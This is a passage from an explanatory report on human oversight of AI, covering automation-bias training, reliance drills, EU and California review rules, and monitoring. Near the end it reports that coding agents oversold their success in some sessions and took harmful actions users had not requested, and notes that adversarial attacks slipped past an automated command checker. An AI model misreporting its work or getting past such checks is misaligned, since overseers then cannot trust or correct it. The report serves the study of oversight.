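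People with higher literacy were not significantly less likely to agree with the wrong answers, or significantly more likely to check answers. Perhaps they were no more likely to doubt the chatbot, but found the right answer more often once they did. Checking seemed to be mostly a personal habit, since 82 people consulted non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 for none. A course that teaches facts about AI without addressing this habit may achieve little.

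The link could also have other causes, because Yazan and colleagues did not teach anyone, and participants rated their literacy only after finishing the questions. Self-ratings are also a doubtful measure. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users overestimated their performance more than novices did. A hospital that evaluates its course by how well informed the nurses feel could therefore badly misjudge it.

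### Professionals with longer training

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, twenty hours of training did not protect doctors from wrong AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

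| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 percentage points. If only the three altered cases were affected, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. Participants could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

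Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial does show that doctors can finish a fairly long course, including lessons on critical evaluation, and still become much less accurate when the AI is wrong.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested on-screen cues with 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors received six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Training had evidently left errors that another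 safeguard could reduce.

Professional experience also helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

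The results for soldiers in training are more encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets learn about AI and high-stakes decisions as part of their education. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

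In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, and after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets were not clearly better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues recorded a rejection of correct advice in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. Judging by the number of trials, these figures seem to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, so they probably overstate how often either group rejected it.

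The study compared two existing groups and did not test the effect of training. The cadets had been admitted to a selective academy, and more of them were men and science students. They took part in 2025, three years after the public. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjusted figures account for this difference in skill, but they can't account for every difference between cadets and civilians. General background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

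One result fits the idea that the cadets had learned something useful. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). A hospital could try to teach its staff to ask how well a system has been tested.

### Practice and reliance drills

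*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a two-hour workshop that combined explanation with practice. French pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models fail, discussed faulty answers and worked on prompts in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

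Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

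The difference for complete prompts was not significant, so the workshop seems to have made pupils more selective, not just more suspicious. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and had modestly higher final scores. Questionnaires about AI and about the pupils' own thinking did not reliably predict their behaviour, which is another reason to test it directly.

The school assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also measured how pupils handled prompts and incomplete answers, an easier task than finding a dangerous mistake in a plausible medical recommendation.

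Practice without feedback may not be enough. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than the other 94 students did, so students could not tell from feeling influenced whether the AI had helped them. The study had no comparison group without the lecture. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such cases with a teacher-led discussion.

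In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately puts errors into AI output and records whether staff catch them, much as companies send employees fake phishing emails. The drill gives staff practice and feedback as well as measuring their performance. The 2024 paper *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposed the idea.

The hospital could build a drill from old emergency cases with known outcomes. It would load the cases into a practice version of the triage screen, change some rankings to match the tool's known failures, and leave the rest correct. Nurses would work through the cases at their normal pace without knowing which rankings were wrong. Immediately afterwards, they would see every error they missed and every correct ranking they overruled. The drill needs correct rankings because, without them, a nurse who rejected everything would get a perfect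 score.

Drills on old cases put no patient at risk, but nurses who know they are in a drill will probably look harder than usual, so they may catch more errors than they would in normal work. Planting errors in live work gives a more realistic catch rate and can also be used as an ongoing check, as long as someone removes each error before it affects a patient.

A drill measures a team's catch rate more precisely than one person's. If a nurse catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the nurse's catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If ten similar nurses catch 120 of 200 between them, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%.

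The evidence for drills is indirect. The French workshop suggests that practice can change behaviour, at least for two days. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Staff who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, and planted errors could keep them alert.

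Drills could also teach nurses to reject too much good advice if errors are much more common in the drill than on the ward, for example one ranking in five rather than one in 50. A convincing trial would randomly assign wards to a course alone or a course with drills, then test both groups several months later on errors new to them.

### Whether training can carry a high tier

Even a successful course may leave too much risk. In the earlier example of a payment system with a 2% error rate and $50,000 errors, suppose that drills raise the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 80%. The residual loss falls from $400 to $200 a case. The saving would pay for a lot of training, but the remaining loss is still twice the $100 that the operator could accept.

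Training also wears off, and these studies provide little evidence of how fast. Puppart and Aru tested pupils straight after the lesson, Fan and colleagues did the same with adults, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. A hospital can't tell from these results what a nurse will remember after six months.

Using the tool may weaken the skill nurses need to catch its errors. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, a news summary, describes an MIT study of 67 people who judged whether headlines and images were genuine. They judged better with AI assistance, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had dropped by 15.3%. If triage nurses lose skill in a similar way, the hospital would have to give them regular practice at ranking patients without the tool, as well as practice at correcting it.

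Staff turnover also leaves gaps in training. Suppose that 30% of nurses leave each year, their replacements arrive evenly through the year, and the hospital runs its course once a year. On average, about 15% of the nurses will not have taken it. If trained nurses catch 80% of errors and untrained ones 60%, the overall catch rate is 77%, but it drops to 60% on a night when the only triage nurse has not taken the course. For a high-tier use, the hospital should train nurses before their first shift with the tool.

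The hospital also cannot train everyone who relies on its systems. Patients who write in about their symptoms may use the messaging tool once a year, and the hospital cannot require them to take a course first. Training might help a nurse who checks the replies, but if replies go straight to patients, the hospital has to protect them in some other way.

Changes to the model can make correct training wrong. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that language models were known to get wrong, but found that newer models answered most of them correctly. A nurse who learned last year that the triage tool underrates heart attacks may now overrule correct rankings and miss new faults that the training didn't cover. After each update, the hospital should run its drill cases through the new model, remove any failures that no longer occur, and look for new ones. It cannot assume that last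 year's catch rate still holds until it has retrained and retested the nurses.

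## Requiring a person to review or approve

Even a well-trained nurse can correct an AI system's wrong ranking only if the hospital lets the nurse see it in time and change it. Requiring a person to review or approve output is meant to provide that opportunity. Laws describe what reviewers must be able to do, but a reviewer who meets those requirements may still catch few errors.

### What the law requires

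#### The EU's Article 14

According to the European Commission's text, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to follow, override and stop it, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use it in a particular case. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the operator to take. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

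The article does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. A hospital could let the triage tool order the queue by itself while a nurse watched and corrected it, if this was enough oversight for the risk.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which a stadium might use to compare faces in a crowd with photographs of banned supporters. The operator may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

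A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes, as when two people assign a tier. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. If one always agrees with the other, they still catch only 60%.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes this requirement easier to meet. As reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 14 Human Oversight*, it allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and says that automatic logs of the separate checks may be sufficient. But a log can show that two people pressed "confirm" without showing that either studied the faces.

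The two-person rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception can therefore remove the second reviewer from decisions in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

#### California's definition of human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions cover significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare, but only if technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The regulations containing these rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

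Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three conditions for involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

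A lender whose loan officers meet all three conditions is outside these rules, so it does not have to give applicants the notice or opt-out that the rules can otherwise require. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use and simplify compliance, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. In the EU, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not lower a system's risk classification.

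California's conditions rule out a person who merely presses "approve". But they give a business a reason to overstate what its reviewers do, and the definition sets no minimum for the time spent on each case or the share of errors caught. If a loan officer spends 30 seconds on each application, an outsider may struggle to prove that the officer did not analyse it.

### What a reviewer needs

Besides knowledge, time and authority, a reviewer needs information from a source other than the system to check the output against. The reviewer also needs a motive to refuse the output, because refusing it means extra work and may annoy a manager.

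| Condition | What the triage nurse needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Clinical skill and familiarity with the tool's weak points | The tool has changed since the training |
| Time | A minute or two before the ranking takes effect | Patients arrive faster than the nurse can check |
| Information | The patient, the notes and the vital signs | The screen shows only the ranking |
| Authority | Permission to change the ranking without asking | Only a doctor can overrule the tool |
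| Motive | A reason to look for errors and no penalty for finding them | The manager counts overrides as delays |

A reviewer catches an error only when all five conditions hold. Even if each held in 90% of the cases where the tool was wrong, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59% of those cases (0.9 to the fifth power), and the reviewer would miss about four errors in ten.

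California's definition covers knowledge, information and authority. The EU Act also covers knowledge and authority, and partly covers information by requiring that overseers be able to understand the system and interpret its output. Neither Article 14 nor California's definition specifies how much time a reviewer should have or addresses motive.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when the reviewer has no time to act. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the Act, recounts that a self-driving car alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. That was too late for any training or authority to help. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes, long enough for the driver to stop paying attention.

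Office reviewers have more time, but often not enough. Commenting on how Google decides whether to ban Gmail accounts, University of Michigan professor Ben Green said that overseers have many cases and work "on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Reviewers may notice a problem and still lack the motivation to correct it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, interviewed hiring and lending professionals about overseeing AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that these professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. It recommends giving reviewers clear guidelines on when to override AI and data on their own performance and possible biases. The guidelines might help a nurse who fears blame for overruling the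 tool, and the data would show them which errors they tend to miss.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer catches 60 errors and misses 40, but also flags 495 correct outputs, so only about 11% of the 555 flagged outputs are wrong.

The table shows how the same reviewer would do if errors were more or less common.

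| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 450 | 57% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 495 | 11% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | About 500 | 1% |

A more accurate system is still better, because fewer errors get through. But as accuracy rises, the reviewer catches fewer errors while raising about as many false alarms. At two minutes per output, reviewing 10,000 outputs takes about 333 hours. That is 33 minutes for each error caught when 10% of outputs are wrong, 5.6 hours when 1% are wrong, and 56 hours when 0.1% are wrong.

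A flag should usually lead to a closer check, such as a second nurse examining the patient, rather than an automatic reversal. If every flag reversed the output, the reviewer in the main example would leave 40 errors in place and create 495 new ones, compared with 100 errors without review. By the review rule, this could be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than about eight times as much harm as overturning a correct output. The operator needs enough staff to do all 555 closer checks.

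#### How attention falls

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches 60% of errors however rare they are, which is probably optimistic. Green (2021) draws on an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: organisations automate tasks partly because people do them unreliably, then rely on people to monitor the machines.

People also have less reason to check a system closely when it is nearly always right. If 1% of rankings were wrong, a triage nurse who sees 60 patients a shift would meet a wrong one only about once every two shifts. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, which found signs of people "falling asleep at the wheel". The more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

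This fits Lyell and Coiera's review, in which consistently accurate systems led to more automation bias. But people may also check an accurate system less because they reasonably trust it, so neither result separates the effect of rare errors from the effect of trust. Either way, an operator who measured the catch rate on an old, error-prone model may overestimate the rate for its more accurate replacement.

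### Reviewers and biased recommendations

Lawmakers often hope that human review will prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether it does in a study for the Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic AI that discriminated.

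The overseers were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. If they had recognised the discrimination and acted on it, they would have followed the fair AI more often than the generic one.

They did not necessarily obey both systems. An earlier account from EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Their failure to distinguish good advice from bad seems to have been a bigger problem than deference to a machine. Ignoring advice does not prevent discrimination either, because reviewers have their own biases. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, though not nationality bias, so changing the system reduced a bias that human review had not.

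In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online screened résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each shortlist had two white men, two equally well qualified men who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five, first without AI and then with recommendations from a simulated AI.

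The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

| AI's recommendations | Share of recommendations for white candidates | Chance that people chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured the others | 0% | 9% |

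The moderate bias in favour of white candidates came from tests of real language models. People reproduced this bias almost exactly, and they resisted only slightly when the bias was total. Under some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who called them poor or unimportant, so an operator can't rely on reviewers' own reports that they ignore the AI.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious bias before screening. This appeared to make them select candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

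The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job because of their choices. Experienced staff might have followed the AI less, as the European professionals seem to have done. Wilson and colleagues set the four-minute limit to match the time pressure of real screening.

Better reviewers would not fully solve the problem of detecting bias. The four main candidates in the study were equally qualified, so choosing any of them was defensible. A recruiter who approves one shortlist cannot tell whether the AI prefers white candidates in 74% of cases or in 50%. To find out, someone has to count the AI's choices across many shortlists, separately from the approvals.

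### A recruitment agency where review helped

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result in the records of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. When a recruiter starts work on a vacancy, an AI system offers a list of 100 candidates. The recruiter can assess the list or skip it before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The screen hides candidates' names, photographs and gender.

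The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each way of working, they divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity and lower figures mean women are underrepresented.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who assessed the list and then searched | 0.854 |

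The figure for AI alone is hypothetical, because it assumes that Jobindex contacted the top recommended candidates without any review. When recruiters assessed the list, the candidates they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, so their review corrected part of the AI's imbalance. The candidates they later found themselves had a ratio of 0.876, higher than when recruiters skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations improved the later search.

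Jobindex let recruiters decide whether to use the AI's list instead of assigning vacancies at random. Recruiters often decided based on how difficult the vacancy seemed or which industry it was in, so differences between vacancies could explain why the combined method did better than recruiters alone. Those differences are less likely to explain the improvement within the AI's own list, because that comparison is between the AI's recommendations and what recruiters did with them.

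A ratio nearer to 1 does not prove that the recruiters chose better candidates. The comparison covers everyone with an available CV, not only people qualified for each job, and Jobindex does not know who was hired.

Several conditions for effective review were present. Recruiters had final responsibility for the candidates they contacted and could reject the whole list. They also had an independent source of information in the database. The gender balance became more even at each stage of scrutiny, from the candidates recruiters saw in a list, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted. A triage nurse is in a similar position only if they can examine the patient and don't have to rely on the tool's summary.

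Human review has also worked outside Jobindex. Green cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Since human review can work, an operator has to find out whether it does in its own setting.

### Approving an agent's commands

The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers working with the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured.

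They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a second AI model to check risky actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's did not change. This is direct evidence that review gets worse with repetition, but it doesn't separate the effect of tiredness from that of having learned that prompts were usually safe. Anthropic also does not say how the study timed the dangerous prompt, so testers who saw it after 50 or more prompts may have differed from those who saw it earlier, for example by clicking faster.

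A more basic weakness of the study is that the testers had nothing of their own at risk. They worked in a test environment, so a careless approval could not delete their files or expose their passwords. Programmers working on their own projects might check more carefully, but they might also check less carefully because they often want to get on with their work and aren't being evaluated.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and a low figure for human review supports its decision to make auto mode the default, so an independent repetition would be useful. But this interest is hardly a reason to dismiss the result, because the gap is so large that even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only 41%. However, the study does not report auto mode's false alarm rate on the same sessions, and a check that blocked every command would have caught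 100% of the dangerous ones.

In ordinary use, few people seem to review every command closely. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 62% have turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe, but it is consistent with the low catch rate in the experiment.

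Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. It also covers only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

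### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Green's argument goes beyond the claim that reviewers miss errors. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that such policies can make matters worse. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A policy allows an agency to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. People mostly cannot do what the policy expects of them.
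3. The policy still reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have had to fix or reject.
4. When an algorithm does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

The third step matters because a safeguard that often fails is still better than none, unless people take more risks because of it. A city might never let software refuse housing benefit by itself, but allow it if a clerk has to sign each refusal. Because the city uses the software only on that condition, it should compare its error rate with the software and clerk to its error rate without the software, not to the error rate of the software without a clerk.

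California's definition creates some of the incentive that worries Green, because a business with a qualifying reviewer avoids the rules on automated decisions. The objection applies less to the EU Act, because a provider must still meet the other high-risk requirements even with human review.

The second step is the most open to dispute. Recruiters at Jobindex and staff in Allegheny County corrected AI errors or imbalances, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. But Green needs only the weaker claim that policymakers should not assume oversight is effective without evidence. The experiments with biased recommendations and dangerous commands support that claim well.

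There is less direct evidence for the third step, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policy. Some would have used the algorithm with nobody checking it, in which case even a poor reviewer is an improvement. Others would have kept a slower process in which officials made their own mistakes. Whether the reassurance does net harm therefore varies by case.

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Private companies could produce the same evidence, but they have no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, so a regulator would probably have to approve the algorithm instead.

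#### Testing reviewers first

One reply is to keep human review but require proof that it works. The article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the AI Act should require randomised trials of oversight as part of the assessment of high-risk systems. It argued that nobody should use a system in the form tested if reviewers could not prevent its biases. This agrees with most of the argument made by Green, who also wants evidence before adoption. But Article 14 as adopted does not require such trials.

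A realistic trial takes a long time when errors are rare. To plant 100 errors at a rate of 1%, the hospital would need 10,000 rankings, or about 167 shifts of 60 patients each. Planting errors more often would shorten the trial but would probably make nurses more alert than usual, so the result would be too favourable.

The expense is easier to justify in a high tier, where a wrong assumption about the catch rate could lead to deaths. A provider could also run one large trial for many hospitals. Each hospital would then need only a smaller test to check whether its own nurses, with their own workload, did about as well.

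#### Pairing people with automated checks

It seems natural to pair a human reviewer with an automated check, which does not get tired. How much this helps depends on which outputs the reviewer sees.

In one arrangement, the person reviews whatever the automated check has allowed. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If the testers and auto mode had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

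In the other arrangement, the person reviews only what the check has flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, if an automated check caught 89 of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% of the correct outputs, the reviewer would receive 188 outputs, nearly half of them actual errors. The reviewer would have more than 50 times as long for each one as when reviewing everything.

This is a much better task for a person, but a reviewer who can release flagged outputs can also release real errors. If the reviewer still recognised only 60% of the flagged errors, the pair would stop 53 errors, fewer than the 60 the reviewer would have caught alone. The reviewer has to recognise at least 67% of the flagged errors for the pair to do better. That seems achievable when the reviewer has more time and errors are more frequent, though the operator should test it.

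Automated checks also miss problems. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples designed to find its weak points, and auto mode still missed 7% of them after Anthropic made improvements. If the checking model resembles the model it checks, both may overlook the same problem. Someone still has to be responsible for those cases, and Green's concern about blame applies if that person is a user who couldn't realistically have noticed the error.

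#### Asking for fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People evidently engage more with a plan, which comes up less often, sets out the purpose of the work and is easier to judge than an isolated command.

Users may, however, reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show that they would notice a dangerous step. A plan also leaves out details. A user might approve "Remove the old test data," and the agent might then run a command that also deletes the customer database. The operator therefore still needs limits or automated checks on the actions that follow an approved plan.

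Combining decisions also makes a mistake in each one more serious. If a person approves 50 small actions separately, missing a bad one may affect one file, but wrongly approving a plan can affect the whole project. Combining them is worthwhile if the person uses the time saved to examine the plan properly. At six seconds a prompt, 50 prompts take five minutes, which is enough to read a short plan and ask a question about it.

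Some work cannot be approved as a single plan. In the hospital, for example, each emergency patient's condition has to be judged separately. The hospital can still reduce the number of decisions a nurse reviews by choosing which ones need approval. A nurse might have to confirm every "non-urgent" ranking before the patient goes to the waiting room, while "urgent" rankings take effect immediately. If 40 of the 60 patients in a shift are ranked urgent, the nurse reviews only the other 20 rankings and has three times as long for each.

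Anthropic applies a similar principle by making auto mode the default for routine work but still advising users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice is consistent with the 13.6% catch rate only if people review a few important changes much better than they review a stream of prompts. That is plausible, but Anthropic's study did not test it. An operator that follows the advice should plant errors in such changes to measure how many its reviewers catch, and meanwhile keep a backup that can undo the ones they miss.

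## Monitoring after deployment and moving a use between tiers

When a hospital tests its triage nurses before launching an AI tool, it learns how well they catch errors from one model, at one workload, with one mix of patients. All of these can change within months. Monitoring therefore has to cover both the system, whose output may get worse, and the people who oversee it, whose attention may fade. A hospital that monitors only one can misread the results. For example, the records look the same whether nurses stop overruling the tool because it has improved or because they are no longer catching its errors.

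Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers. In the hospital, a nurse would correct rankings as they appear, a safety officer would look across many cases for drift (a gradual change in how well the tool performs), and a compliance officer could use patients' reports to insist on retraining. The nurse sees one patient at a time, so the safety officer would have to notice if the tool underrates a whole group.

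### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **About the system** | | |
| Errors in a random sample | How often the output is wrong | Rare errors, and errors the checker doesn't recognise |
| Complaints | Harm that people noticed | Harm to people who don't know AI was involved |
| Incident reports | How a serious failure happened | Failures that nobody reports |
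| Drift | That the inputs or outputs have changed | Whether the change is a fault |
| **About the reviewers** | | |
| Override rate | How often they change the output | Whether they change the right outputs |
| Review time | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the case | Whether a longer review was careful |
| Planted errors caught | The catch rate for errors of that kind | The catch rate for unfamiliar errors |

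Suppose the nurses on each of two wards see 1,000 rankings and overrule 18, correctly in every case. Both wards have an override rate of 1.8%, but if the tool made 20 errors on one ward and 100 on the other, the nurses missed two errors on the first and 82 on the second.

Real data on programmers show the same ambiguity. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with AI coding agents. When the agent wrote nearly all the code that went into the project, developers kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. The researchers note that this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. A separate security scan found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by agents and 0.15 in the shared code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but high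 acceptance clearly did not guarantee quality.

An agent's own account of its work is not a safe substitute for monitoring. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their data by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions.

Incident counts depend on someone noticing and reporting each incident. The US accident investigator NTSB (2026) examined two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partly automated driving system, and identified a safety issue in how poorly informed manufacturers were about such crashes. It recommended requiring new cars with this kind of system to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically. The hospital could similarly have its records system automatically flag every patient whom the tool ranked as non-urgent and who then needed emergency treatment, without waiting for a nurse to file a report.

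### How much sampling a tier needs

If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/n for small error rates. An error-free sample of 300 therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%, and lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free outputs.

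This assumes the checkers recognise every error. If they catch only a share d, they find errors at the rate p × d, and the limit rises to 3/(n × d). With a catch rate of 60%, finding no errors in 300 outputs shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. With a catch rate of 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the limit would be about 7%.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed if checkers catch everything | Clean outputs needed if they catch 60% | Checking time at 60%, two minutes each |
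|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 100 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 167 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 | 1,667 hours |

To choose a row, the operator can divide the average loss it will accept per case by the loss from one error. If an error costs $20 and the operator accepts an average loss of $1, it can tolerate a 5% error rate, and 60 clean outputs are enough. In the earlier payment example, an error costs $50,000 and the operator accepts an average loss of $100, so it can tolerate a 0.2% error rate. That takes 1,500 clean payments, or 2,500 if checkers catch 60% of errors. The sample must come from payments that reviewers have already approved, because the $100 limit applies to the loss that remains after review.

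The operator should fix the sample size in advance. One error in 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. An operator that dislikes this result may be tempted to discard the sample and draw another. If the true error rate is 1%, a single sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no errors, but the chance that at least one of ten such samples contains no errors is about 40%.

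A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients. If 2% of emergency patients have a particular condition, a random sample of 300 includes about six of them. Even if all six are ranked correctly, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in that group, so the hospital needs a separate sample of such patients. Small samples also make drift hard to detect. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of errors in a monthly sample of 300 would rise from three to six, but a sample with six or more errors would occur about 8% of the time even if the rate were still 1%.

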